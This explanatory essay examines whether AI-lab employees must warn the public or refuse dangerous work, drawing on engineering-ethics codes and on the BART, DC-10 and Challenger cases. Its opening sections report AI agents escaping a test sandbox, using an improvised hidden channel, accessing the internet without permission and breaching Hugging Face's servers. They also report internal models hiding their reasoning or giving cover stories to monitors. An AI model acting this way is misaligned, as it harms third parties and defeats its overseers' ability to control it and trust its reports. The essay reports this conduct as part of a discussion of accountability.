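# Duties of AI employees to warn the public and refuse dangerous work

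## What AI employees know and what they can do about it

People who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes come to believe that their employer is endangering the public. What they then owe the public is a question of professional ethics, and engineers and philosophers debated older versions of it long before large AI models existed. The question includes when an employee may speak out, refuse an assignment or resign, and when she must do so.

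The employers are the AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The subject is broader than whistleblowing, the term people often use for it. Whistleblowing means that a current or former member of an organisation discloses serious wrongdoing or danger in it to someone who could act on it. An engineer who declines a task or silently resigns may be responding to the same danger, but she isn't disclosing it.

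### What insiders see

Employees of an AI lab know things that nobody else does, such as how a model behaved in tests before its release, what went wrong along the way and whether managers decided to carry on. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in a 2024 open letter that the companies hold "substantial non-public information" about their systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*.

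Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said that by late 2026 both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything the public could use, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some sources thought the problem of controlling such models could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that Anthropic might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Readers outside the companies can't judge which of these accounts is right.

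In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could exploit software flaws. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and, mostly between July 11 and 13, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion and made it public on July 16 in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose AI was behind it. OpenAI did not know either. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, it contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer. It did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20. The public learned of this on July 21, when OpenAI (2026) announced it.

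Some people at OpenAI had seen earlier signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, says that in late May an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages through an improvised channel and agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same channel on June 27, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the channel or what the messages meant. So for about eight weeks, some employees had seen something that nobody outside could have known about. But they knew only part of what was happening, and by OpenAI's account nobody understood the wider implications at the time.

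AI companies voluntarily publish a good deal of information. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model that appears to be stronger than its best released one, said it had no plan to release it, and raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment (AI acting against its developers' intentions) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Publishing such unflattering information counts in the company's favour, but the company still chooses what to disclose and when. As of April 2026 the United States federal government required no transparency from AI companies, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

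Independent investigators fill part of the gap. After the July attack, OpenAI invited in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three people spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the events of May, and it could redact non-public information from what they published. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, and it praised OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand transcripts. It also acknowledged in a footnote that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgment calls in drafting,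 though it stood by its findings.

A full investigation would trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes address its causes. METR estimates that this could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to widen access for outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. If he and his counterparts at other companies keep such promises, less will depend on the conscience of individual employees. For now, outside evaluators need an invitation to see what employees see in an ordinary week.

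### What an employee can do

An employee who has seen something alarming has more choices than silence or the front page. From mildest to strongest, they are:

- an internal report
- a refusal
- a quiet resignation
- a public resignation
- a confidential report to an authority
- a public warning that reveals no secrets
- the disclosure of secrets

These acts are ordered roughly by how far each takes the matter out of the company's control. Acts that take it further do not always require more personal sacrifice. An employee may sacrifice much less by reporting confidentially to an official than by walking out.

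An internal report is a concern raised inside the company, with a manager, a safety committee or the board. It is usually the least demanding step and the easiest to take back, since a mistaken worry can end with a conversation, and it puts almost nobody else at risk. It can also be the most useful. OpenAI conceded that some of the early signals before the Hugging Face attack could have led to an earlier response, and the people who could have responded were colleagues of those who had noticed the signals. However, the person who receives an internal report may be the one who made the decision in question. Reporting internally is also not always safe. KJZZ reports that three employees whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026 say the company punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

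An employee can refuse a particular assignment without resigning. Doing so may damage her relationship with her manager or, at worst, lead to her losing her job. If someone later persuades her that the work is safe, she can still take it up. The effect on others depends largely on what she refuses. If she was going to make a dangerous model more capable, her refusal may slow that work a little, or a less careful colleague may take over. If she was going to monitor the model, refusing could increase the danger.

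Resigning has a financial cost because AI labs pay a large part of their researchers' compensation in shares, or rights to receive shares, that vest, meaning that the employee earns them in instalments over a fixed period. Under an even four-year schedule, someone who leaves after two years keeps half of the grant (her vested equity) and normally forfeits the rest. Her vested equity has no fixed value, and she may have to wait for a chance to sell it while the company is not listed on a stock exchange.

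*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars, with favourable vesting schedules, for the most sought-after researchers. These researchers have a great deal to lose by leaving, though they can also best afford to leave. In 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff could forfeit even their vested equity if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would change the paperwork, according to Tom's Guide.

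An employee who resigns quietly gives up a job that is difficult, if not impossible, to get back, and she tells nobody why. She stops contributing to work that she thinks is wrong, and that may be all she wants. But the public learns nothing, and the company loses someone who was worried about the work.

An employee who resigns publicly also explains why she is leaving. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 with an essay in the *New York Times* (Scripps News, *AI safety shake-up*), and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that September with a long post accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Listeners have some reason to believe a person who has just given up a well-paid job. But other labs may hesitate to hire her. She can later correct a public accusation but not fully take it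 back, and if it is wrong, it also harms her former colleagues.

An employee can report confidentially to a regulator, a prosecutor or a legislator. She can keep her job as long as her identity stays hidden, and she can share sensitive details without making them public, so a confidential report is less risky for third parties than publication. She cannot call off an investigation once it has begun. It is also hard to find an official who has both the power to act and the expertise to understand the problem, particularly when the danger breaks no law. Some officials have shown interest. The attorney general of Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, Axios reports. After Mills's article appeared, a member of Congress, Greg Casar, said that Americans deserved to hear from the worried employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly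 Warn*.

Employees can also warn the public without quitting or revealing company secrets. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend (alignment science), publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote a similar thread in a personal capacity, Nolan reports. Labs have tolerated a lot of this; Curi describes their rules on what researchers may post as largely freewheeling. An employee elsewhere, or one who is easier to replace, might be punished for it. A mistaken warning may frighten people needlessly, and even a correct one can hurt colleagues whose savings are in the company's shares. The main limitation of such warnings is that they give the public a judgment without the evidence, so people have to decide how much to trust someone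 like Hubinger.

Disclosing secrets, the strongest act on the list, would supply the evidence. An employee might give the press or the public internal test results, transcripts or training methods. She risks dismissal and a lawsuit, and the disclosure can't be undone. It may also harm other people. For example, OpenAI's agents had used a previously unknown flaw in another vendor's software, which OpenAI then reported to the vendor for repair. If an employee had published the agents' full transcripts before the repair, her warning would also have shown attackers how to exploit the flaw.

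In practice the acts overlap. Mills's sources told a journalist anonymously that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a cover story to the people monitoring them. Whether that was a warning or a leak depends on how much detail the sources gave and what they had promised their employers.

### Permission, duty and supererogation

Some of these acts may be morally permitted for an employee, and some may be required or go beyond duty. An act is permitted if it would not be wrong to do it, and forbidden if it would. It is required, or a duty, if it would be wrong *not* to do it. It is supererogatory if it is good to do but more than duty requires, as when someone gives a kidney to a stranger. Every required act is also permitted, but many permitted acts are not required, and most of those, such as changing jobs for a shorter commute, are not supererogatory either.

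These are verdicts on an act after all the reasons have been weighed. A promise of confidentiality is a reason against disclosure even when the danger to the public outweighs it.

Suppose a researcher has twice seen a model escape its test environment, and her manager has dismissed the matter. She could describe the problem publicly without revealing any secret or breaking any promise, so she would wrong nobody and has a right to warn. Suppose also that her residence permit depends on her job, that two episodes are only suggestive, and that outside evaluators will review the same logs next month. Speaking now may be admirable, but she has a duty to do so only if waiting a month would be wrong, and that is much harder to argue.

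Talk of a "right to warn" makes it easy to miss the difference between being allowed to warn and being obliged to. The phrase means both that an employee does nothing wrong by speaking and that her employer would do wrong by punishing her for it. Both can be true while she remains free to keep silent, just as a citizen with the right to vote may stay home on election day. Conversely, someone may have a duty to warn even though no law protects her from the consequences.

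Not everyone accepts that some acts are supererogatory, meaning good but beyond duty. On a strict utilitarian view, people must always do whatever has the best results, so if warning the public would have the best results, the researcher must do it, even at the risk of losing a residence permit. Most people find this too harsh and think that some heroic acts are not required. But the view still gives us reason to question calling a warning "beyond duty" merely because it would be unpleasant to give.

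The verdict can also differ between acts by the same person on the same day. If an engineer at OpenAI had noticed the agents' messages in late May 2026, she could have told the security team in an email, and it is hard to think of an excuse for not doing so. The case for posting about the messages on social media that afternoon would have been weaker, because so little was understood and nobody inside the company had yet had a chance to respond. If the security team had heard her out and done nothing, the case for going further would have been stronger in July than in May.

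## The engineer's duty to put public safety first

Engineering societies have written rules for an engineer who reports a danger and sees no action taken. These rules rest on the paramountcy clause, the principle that public safety, health and welfare come before duties to an employer or client. The first canon of the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American body for licensed engineers, requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public." The fourth canon requires them to act as "faithful agents or trustees" for each employer or client. Because the first duty is "paramount," it overrides the second when an engineer cannot fulfil both.

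Two other societies are closer to AI work. An older wording of the *Code of Ethics* of IEEE, the largest society of electrical and electronic engineers, committed members to make engineering decisions "consistent with" public safety and to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public or the environment. The current wording adds a commitment to "hold paramount" the public's safety. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computer scientists and programmers, adopted its present code in 2018. That code makes the public good the primary consideration and requires members to report signs of risks that might cause harm. It says that whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do nothing, but that misguided reports can themselves do harm.

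### How public safety came first

American engineers took about a century to agree that public safety comes first. In 1877 Gabriel Leverich, the secretary of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), proposed a resolution declaring it unprofessional for engineers to keep working when their employers overruled them on serious risks to life and property. The society's board rejected it. According to Hoke (2007), ASCE's general counsel, most of the society's leaders saw professional conduct as a matter of personal honour. They believed that no respectable engineer would put business before the public welfare, so the resolution seemed unnecessary at best and insulting at worst.

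When the societies did adopt codes, they wrote mainly about clients and competitors. In 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers, a predecessor of IEEE, told members to treat protecting a client's or employer's interests as their "first professional obligation" and to keep technical criticism out of the newspapers. ASCE's 1914 code had six articles, on matters such as undercutting another engineer's fees, and none mentioned a duty to the public.

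In *Three myths about codes of engineering ethics*, the philosopher Michael Davis (2001) rejects as a myth the usual account that the earliest codes put loyalty to the client or employer ahead of the public interest. He seems right about the ASCE code, which left out the public and so didn't rank it second. Hoke (2014) also thinks the engineers who adopted that code considered public welfare too basic to the work to need stating. The electrical engineers' code, reprinted in *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis 1992), is harder to reconcile with Davis's view. It told an engineer to make every effort to remedy dangerous defects and to bring them to the attention of his client or employer, but it gave him nobody else to tell if they ignored him.

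The American Association of Engineers called the duty to public welfare "paramount to all other obligations" in 1924, though Luegenbiehl and Davis think such early attempts achieved little. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) did not adopt such a clause until 1976.

Hoke illustrates the change with an engineer hired to check how a company disposes of manufacturing waste. She finds that the company is breaking the law. It accepts her report, reminds her that she signed a confidentiality agreement, and seems unlikely to fix the problem. She tells nobody else. Her silence might have been acceptable under the code of 1914, but Hoke concludes that it would violate the code of 2014 because it may have left the public unprotected.

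### What an overruled engineer must do

If someone overrules an engineer's judgment and this endangers life or property, the current NSPE code, last revised in 2019, requires her to notify her employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". The code also forbids her to complete or sign plans that do not conform to applicable engineering standards. If the client or employer insists, she must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. The code requires confidentiality, but one of its confidentiality rules makes an exception for disclosures that the law or the code authorises or requires.

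When an employer ignores a danger, the code directs the engineer to an authority but does not oblige her to go to the press. She may express technical opinions in public if she knows the facts and is competent in the subject. IEEE's 1979 code came closer to requiring public speech, since it directed members to "speak out against abuses" affecting public safety.

The term "appropriate authority" appears in many engineering codes, but according to an article published by NSPE, it gives engineers no clear guidance about where to report. While an engineer worried about a bridge can at least start with the agency that inspects bridges, AI employees have no obvious equivalent.

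NSPE set up a Board of Ethical Review in 1954 to decide how its rules apply to particular cases (NSPE, 2026). One of the Board's early opinions concerns an automated mass transit system that failed its final tests. To meet its contract, the manufacturer decided to ship the equipment anyway without telling the client, over the objections of the engineer in charge. The Board concluded that the engineer was ethically obliged to exhaust every avenue of appeal inside the company. If that failed, he had to tell his employer what he was about to do and then inform the client and the responsible authorities. The Board put public safety above his duty of confidentiality. Engineers on the Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) system in California later faced a real problem of this kind.

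Case 65-12, from 1965, is about refusing work. Company A designed machinery for Company B to build. B's engineers concluded that errors in the design might endanger the lives of people near the machine. Company A replied that its own engineers considered the design safe, and B's managers ordered the work to go ahead. The code of the time barred engineers from completing, signing or sealing unsafe plans. B's engineers were only being asked to build from plans that others had already signed, so the code, read literally, allowed them to proceed.

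The Board rejected this reading as too narrow, according to NSPE. It held that the rule was meant to keep engineers from taking any part in engineering operations that endanger the public. The Board said B's engineers should propose sending the dispute to impartial experts. The engineers should also refuse to work on the machine until they were satisfied that it was safe, even if they lost their jobs. The Board did not try to determine whether they were right about the machine. It treated the dispute as an honest difference of opinion and still expected them to act on their own judgment.

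This reasoning applies easily to an AI lab. A researcher who prepares training data for a model she considers unsafe is taking part in building it, even if she never signs an approval for its release.

It is less clear how much authority Case 65-12 still has. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* warns that opinions from before 1980 may no longer be valid. The Board also later described the case more mildly. In Case 92-4, which Online Ethics Center's *Duty of Government Engineer* reproduces, it recalled that the engineers were "ethically justified in refusing", which makes refusal sound permitted, not required. The rule on plans now refers only to applicable engineering standards and no longer mentions designs that are unsafe to the public. However, the Board wrote in 1982 that the code requires an engineer to withdraw and report when the public is in danger, so the duty did not disappear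 with the old wording.

That statement comes from Case 82-5, which concerned waste. An engineer at a defence contractor told his superiors that a subcontractor's deficient work was causing excessive costs and delays. They rejected his criticism, put a critical memorandum in his file and placed him on three months' probation. He kept objecting and asked the Board what his duty was. NSPE reports that the Board found no obligation to continue his campaign or report his concerns to an authority. He had an ethical *right* to do so, as a matter of personal conscience, though he might well lose his job for it.

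By this reasoning, an AI employee may report her company if she thinks it is overcharging the government, and must report it if she thinks its model could help someone build a weapon. Many worries inside AI labs fall between these two cases. Shortening the schedule for safety tests harms nobody by itself, but it may lead a company to release a dangerous model.

The clause's scope also depends on who counts as "the public". Luegenbiehl and Davis consider two obvious readings. If the word means everyone more or less equally, the clause covers almost nothing, because few dangers fall on everyone alike. If it means anyone at all, engineers must never endanger even one person, and it is hard to see how they could then build cars or bridges. The worst fear of some AI employees, that AI will kill everyone, is unusual in that it would count as a danger to the public on either reading. More ordinary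 AI harms, such as fraud against elderly people, fall on only some people, so they count only on the second reading, which also seems to rule out cars and bridges.

### Whether the clause binds AI employees

Most employees of AI labs are not formally bound by engineering codes, because they have no engineering licence and belong to no body that could discipline them. NSPE presents its code as what licensed professional engineers are required to do, and Davis notes in a classification of codes that IEEE's applies only to its members. Some engineering societies have begun to address AI, but the Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE) in Britain did so by advising its members on using AI tools, which is little help to the people who build them.

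But most American engineers have no licence either, Luegenbiehl and Davis point out, and engineering societies generally do not enforce their codes. A member who violates one mostly risks a guilty conscience and the bad opinion of people who know what she did. So if the public-safety clause binds an unlicensed engineer at a car company, a researcher at OpenAI can't be exempt merely because she has no licence or faces no professional discipline.

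The lack of an agreed safety standard is a more serious problem. A structural engineer can check a beam against a building code, but AI researchers have no comparable standard for how often a model may deceive the people monitoring it before it becomes too dangerous to release, and competent researchers disagree. A rule against departing from applicable standards therefore gives them little guidance. But other engineers have also had to judge new technology without a manual, including those who advised against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Without a standard, engineers have more difficulty telling whether the public is in danger, but their duty still applies if it is.

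Another objection is that AI employees never agreed to any of these codes. Luegenbiehl and Davis reply that an engineer's obligations come from fairness rather than from a promise, since she could not escape them by refusing to join an engineering society. If engineers had no shared rule about safety, an engineer whose employer asked her to do something profitable but dangerous could object only on personal grounds, and her employer could replace her with someone who had no such qualms. If engineers generally put safety first, she can refuse *as an engineer*, with some hope that her employer will defer to her and her colleagues will support her.

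Every engineer benefits from this convention. An engineer who breaks it when it becomes inconvenient will have to justify doing so by her own interests or her company's. She could not accept that excuse from other engineers without destroying the convention, so it would be unfair to make an exception for herself.

On this view, AI work could be a profession without any licence or legal recognition. Its members only need to make a practice of cooperating to serve a shared ideal, which a code then spells out. However, Byrne (2000), reviewing Davis's book *Thinking Like an Engineer*, thinks judging engineering largely by its codes leads, perhaps inevitably, to conflicting results.

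The argument from fairness also depends on engineers generally acting as the code requires, whether or not they have read it. If they don't, the code has no practical force, and each engineer has to rely on her own judgment.

AI employees probably don't meet this condition. They show some signs of a shared practice. Employees of rival companies signed the same open letter in 2024, and researchers such as Hubinger have warned the public while keeping their jobs. But many of their colleagues continue doing work that worries them, and researchers have no common rule for when others will expect them to refuse or will support them if they do. Someone who refuses today can't count on her replacement to refuse as well. Since a researcher gains little from other people's restraint, it is hard to accuse her of taking unfair advantage of it. Luegenbiehl and Davis suggest that engineering might still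 be a profession in the making because its societies have not agreed on a single code, a description that fits AI work much better.

A different argument appeals to the public's reliance on experts. People outside an AI lab cannot check its unpublished test results, just as drivers cannot check the calculations behind a bridge. However, drivers trust bridge engineers partly because the profession has long assured them that safety comes first. An AI researcher gives no such assurance merely by taking a job. But if she has told legislators or journalists that her team would never release a model it considered dangerous, she has given them that assurance, and they are entitled to expect her to act on it.

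The most convincing argument is that anyone with the power to do serious harm to strangers must take care not to, even without a code or an assurance. An amateur who builds a dam above a village has this duty as much as a licensed engineer does, and his lack of a licence makes his conduct worse. AI employees have this kind of power, at least collectively, if the dangers are nearly as great as some of them believe.

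### The same duty without a code

In one sense of the term, engineering ethics is just ordinary morality applied to engineering. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and engineering* explains that codes of ethics then only help engineers see what they ought to do anyway. This seems correct for the most serious dangers.

In the earlier case, a model has twice escaped its test environment, and a manager tells an engineer to keep training it to exploit software flaws with the same safeguards. If she does, she helps impose a serious risk on people who have not agreed to it. Under the ordinary duty not to endanger others, she should stop until somebody fixes the safeguards or shows her that she is mistaken. The Board told Company B's engineers to do the same. She can still learn from the Board's advice, such as to propose an impartial review and to tell her employer before going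 to anyone else.

Ordinary morality is more lenient than the code when the risk is small. Luegenbiehl and Davis give the example of a parent who drives a child to school instead of sending him by bus. The extra car makes a fatal accident slightly more likely, but nobody thinks the parent has done wrong, because people may give special weight to those close to them. An AI employee may likewise give some weight to her family's income if her work adds only a little to the risk strangers face. In Case 65-12, by contrast, the Board treated following the code as more important than even keeping one's job.

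The ordinary duty also requires less of people who know about a danger but do not contribute to it. Suppose a colleague who maintains the company's billing software hears about the two escapes over lunch. She is not endangering anyone, so any duty she has to act comes from the general duty to warn others of serious harm when doing so requires only a modest sacrifice. That duty weakens as the sacrifice grows. She should probably email the security team, but it is much less clear that she must risk her job by contacting a legislator. NSPE's early canons were stricter about reporting inside the company. They required an engineer to alert the people responsible for dangerous work even if he had no part in it. The present rule about overruled engineers would not cover her, because nobody has overruled her judgment.

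## Engineers who warned: five precedents

An engineer who accepts that public safety comes first still has to decide whether her evidence is good enough, whom to tell and what to do if nobody listens. Five American cases have become standard examples of these decisions. In three, people died after someone had raised a concern inside the company. In all five, the engineers knew less at the time than readers know now.

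### BART: three engineers and a board member

The Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) was to carry passengers around San Francisco in automatically controlled trains at up to 80 miles an hour. Westinghouse was building the control system. Holger Hjortsvang, a BART systems engineer, spent ten months with Westinghouse's computer group and came away with grave doubts. He put his concerns to his superiors in person and in five memos, the earliest from April 1969. In one he predicted that failures in the full system would stop a train every three and a half hours on average. Max Blankenzee, a programmer, made similar criticisms, and his superiors warned him not to become a troublemaker. Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer in another section, objected to the way BART and its contractors supervised the testing. Unger's *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang* reconstructs these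 events from more than 40 letters, memos, reports and news articles.

In late 1971 the three engineers went to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board of directors. This was still an internal report, since the board governed BART. But Helix, after giving a report to the rest of the board, took the dispute to the press. Friedlander's *The Case of the Three Engineers vs. BART* reports that Hjortsvang later said he had gone to Helix in a last attempt to get management's attention and had thought publicity the worst thing that could happen to their proposals.

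The board heard the criticisms at a public meeting in February 1972 and voted ten to two (eight to two in one account) to support its managers. The managers then worked out who had gone to Helix. In early March they told the three engineers to resign or be fired. When the engineers refused, the managers fired them without written reasons. Friedlander reports that BART's general manager accused them of disloyalty.

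BART opened part of the line on September 11, 1972. Three weeks later the automatic control failed and a train overran the station at Fremont, injuring several passengers. By then Bruder had asked the California Society of Professional Engineers for help, and its report had prompted the state legislature to investigate. That investigation, a panel of distinguished engineers and several other studies broadly confirmed the three engineers' concerns. A year after the opening, BART still relied on traditional methods to control its trains.

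The engineers had good evidence that the project was in trouble, though they had not forecast this accident. According to Unger, they criticized unreliable equipment, weak supervision and unrealistic opening dates. Westinghouse also disputed how much protection the system needed. IEEE Spectrum reported that the company called a $1.3 million backup system unnecessary even as BART was installing it. Unger sides with the engineers, and BART's managers refused to give him their reasons. His *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case* lists a 1980 book, *Divided Loyalties*, that gives mainly management's point of view.

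The three engineers sued BART for $885,000. In January 1975 IEEE filed a brief on their behalf, urging the court to rule that an engineer's employment contract includes an implied promise to protect public safety, so an employer who fires her for keeping that promise breaks the contract. The brief did not address the facts of the case. Such a ruling would have turned a duty in a code of ethics into a right that engineers could enforce.

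The court never ruled on the question. Soon after IEEE filed its brief, BART offered the engineers a settlement, reportedly of $75,000, and they accepted. They were short of money, and they had weakened their case by falsely denying to management that they were behind Helix's intervention. In its opinion on a faulty transit system, NSPE's Board of Ethical Review told an engineer to inform his employer before raising the problem with outsiders. If the BART engineers had been that open with management, they might have lost their jobs even sooner, but they would have had a stronger case in court.

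### The DC-10: a memo that stayed inside the company

Dan Applegate, director of product engineering at Convair, warned only his own managers. Convair built cargo doors for the DC-10 airliner under a contract with McDonnell Douglas. On June 12, 1972, a rear cargo door burst off an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Pressure in the cargo hold dropped at once, and the air in the passenger cabin pushed the floor down into the hold, damaging the control cables that ran beneath it. The captain had practised in a simulator steering with the engines alone, and he landed the plane with all 67 people alive, as Smithsonian magazine's *A Tale of Two DC-10s* recounts.

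Two weeks later Applegate wrote a blunt memo reminding his superior that a door had blown out in a ground test in 1970 and dismissing McDonnell Douglas's planned repairs as "Bandaid fixes", according to Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009). He argued that even a perfect door would not make the aircraft safe, because a bomb or a collision could also cause a sudden loss of pressure and collapse the floor. The floor needed vents to let the air through. He expected aircraft to be lost during the DC-10's service life of twenty years or more unless the design changed. He wanted Convair to raise the matter with McDonnell Douglas immediately.

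Convair never warned McDonnell Douglas. According to Design News, Convair's managers assumed McDonnell Douglas already knew about the problems. An encyclopedia article, *DC-10 Case*, gives a financial reason. Convair's contract required it to object to the design philosophy at the design stage or pay for changes later, and finished planes were already leaving the factory. Both explanations may be true.

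The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could order repairs, and its staff had drafted a mandatory directive. But its head reached a "gentleman's agreement" with McDonnell Douglas that let the company send airlines service bulletins, which had no legal force. One bulletin called for an inch-wide window through which a baggage handler could check a locking pin. Another called for a plate to stop anyone from forcing the handle shut on an unlocked door. Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery* reported that three inspectors signed records stating that McDonnell Douglas had modified a plane destined for Turkish Airlines, and that the company later admitted it had not done the work.

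On March 3, 1974, that plane lost its rear cargo door minutes after leaving Paris. The floor collapsed, the crew lost control and all 346 people on board died. Three days later the FAA made the door modifications mandatory. The order took effect immediately, according to a letter from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The FAA later also required a redesigned door and vents in the floor.

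Applegate's prediction was accurate, but it is unclear how much he could have achieved by going to the FAA. The NTSB had already recommended changes to both the door and the floor after the Windsor accident. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reports that FAA inspectors also knew about the blowout in 1970. A French commission of inquiry, whose findings the FAA has published, concluded that all the relevant risks had been evident since Windsor.

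But Applegate could have told the FAA that he, a senior engineer at the company that built the door, expected the repairs to fail. He might also have pointed it to a Convair analysis that identified nine ways the door could endanger lives, including the sequence that occurred twice in flight. The FAA never saw that analysis, according to a presentation by the law firm Clyde & Co, *CAW Case Studies in Engineering and Ethical Failures*.

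Lawsuits after the crash made the memo public, and Applegate did not comment publicly on the affair. Design News notes that many people regard his conduct as a model of engineering ethics. But he did not go far enough by the standard of the Board's transit opinion, because he told neither the client, McDonnell Douglas, nor the FAA.

### Challenger: a warning the night before

Roger Boisjoly worked for Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters. Each booster was built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. When the booster ignited, the pressure opened the joint slightly, and the rings had to spring back quickly enough to fill the gap, but rubber springs back more slowly when it is cold. After a cold launch in January 1985, engineers found that hot gas had leaked past some of the primary rings. AmericaSpace's *A Catastrophe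 of the Highest Order* (2012) describes that flight as a narrowly averted disaster.

That July, Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering. On another flight, a primary ring in the booster's nozzle had failed to seal and the backup had eroded. Boisjoly warned that if the same thing happened in a joint between the booster's segments, it would be a "jump ball", a toss-up, whether the joint held. He expected a failure to kill the crew, according to the memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces. An unofficial team had already begun looking for a solution, but the shuttle kept flying.

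In a teleconference with NASA on January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the joints on the coldest earlier flight. That night's forecast for the Florida launch site implied that the joints would be at about 29 degrees.

The engineers' data looked inconclusive. The coldest flight had shown serious leakage past the rings, but so had one at 75 degrees. They had left out the flights without ring damage. Nobody on the call presented a comparison of every flight, which would have shown a much clearer pattern: all four flights at 63 degrees or below had ring damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66 degrees or above.

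NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and one asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April to launch. Thiokol's managers then held a private discussion, in which one of them told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They withdrew the recommendation over the objections of Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation to launch. The next morning, a joint in the right-hand booster failed and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing its crew of seven.

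The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* concluded that the officials who made the final decision did not know about Thiokol's original written advice or its engineers' continuing opposition, and that they were highly unlikely to have launched if they had known all the facts. Boisjoly might therefore have stopped the launch by telephoning the right person at NASA, without going to a newspaper. But he had only about twelve hours to find that person, and he could reasonably have assumed that NASA's managers would pass on such a serious dispute.

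Boisjoly testified to the Rogers Commission on February 14 and 25 and gave it his memo. Colleagues shunned him and he left Thiokol, though in 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award for scientific freedom and responsibility, according to Letters of Note's *The result would be a catastrophe* (2009). McDonald also testified. Thiokol moved him to a lesser job, but under pressure from Congress it then put him in charge of redesigning the joint. The shuttle did not fly again for more than two and a half years.

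### How danger came to seem normal

People usually tell the Challenger story as one of good engineers and bad managers, and the Rogers Commission's findings partly support this. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of its Marshall Space Flight Center, recounts the commission's conclusion that managers at Thiokol and Marshall knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The commission also found that NASA had minimised the growing problem in its briefings for managers.

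The sociologist Diane Vaughan re-examined the records for her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* and came to a different view. She found that a group of engineers and managers had gradually changed their idea of what was safe, a process she called the *normalisation of deviance*. She did not find managers knowingly risking astronauts' lives to keep to a schedule.

The original design allowed for no erosion of the O-rings. When engineers first saw some, in 1981, they investigated, calculated how much erosion a ring could survive, and noted that there was a second ring as a backup. They concluded that the shuttle could fly. It came back safely, which seemed to confirm their analysis. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Each step passed formal review, so everyone involved could believe they were following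 the rules.

In Vaughan's account, the engineers helped create the problem. Boisjoly's own memo supports her, since he wrote that people had mistakenly accepted flying "without fear of failure" while studying the joint. Vaughan also thought Thiokol's case on the teleconference was weak by the standards engineers and managers shared, because they expected numbers and Boisjoly had mostly observations and a well-founded suspicion.

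Her account explains the years before the launch better than it explains the final evening. By July 1985 at least one engineer no longer thought the damage was normal, and he plainly told a vice president so. During the teleconference, NASA's managers in effect asked Thiokol to prove that the launch was unsafe, when contractors normally had to show that it was safe. Managers can be at fault for that even if they meant no harm.

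If Vaughan is right, employees can't rely on noticing outrageous conduct, because there may be none. They would do better to write down what would count as unacceptable before the first anomaly and compare each new result with that. Hoke reports that McDonald similarly urged organisations to keep a record of past anomalies, and that he criticised managers who had disregarded warning signs about cold launches because the data were ambiguous.

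### Citicorp: an engineer who reported himself

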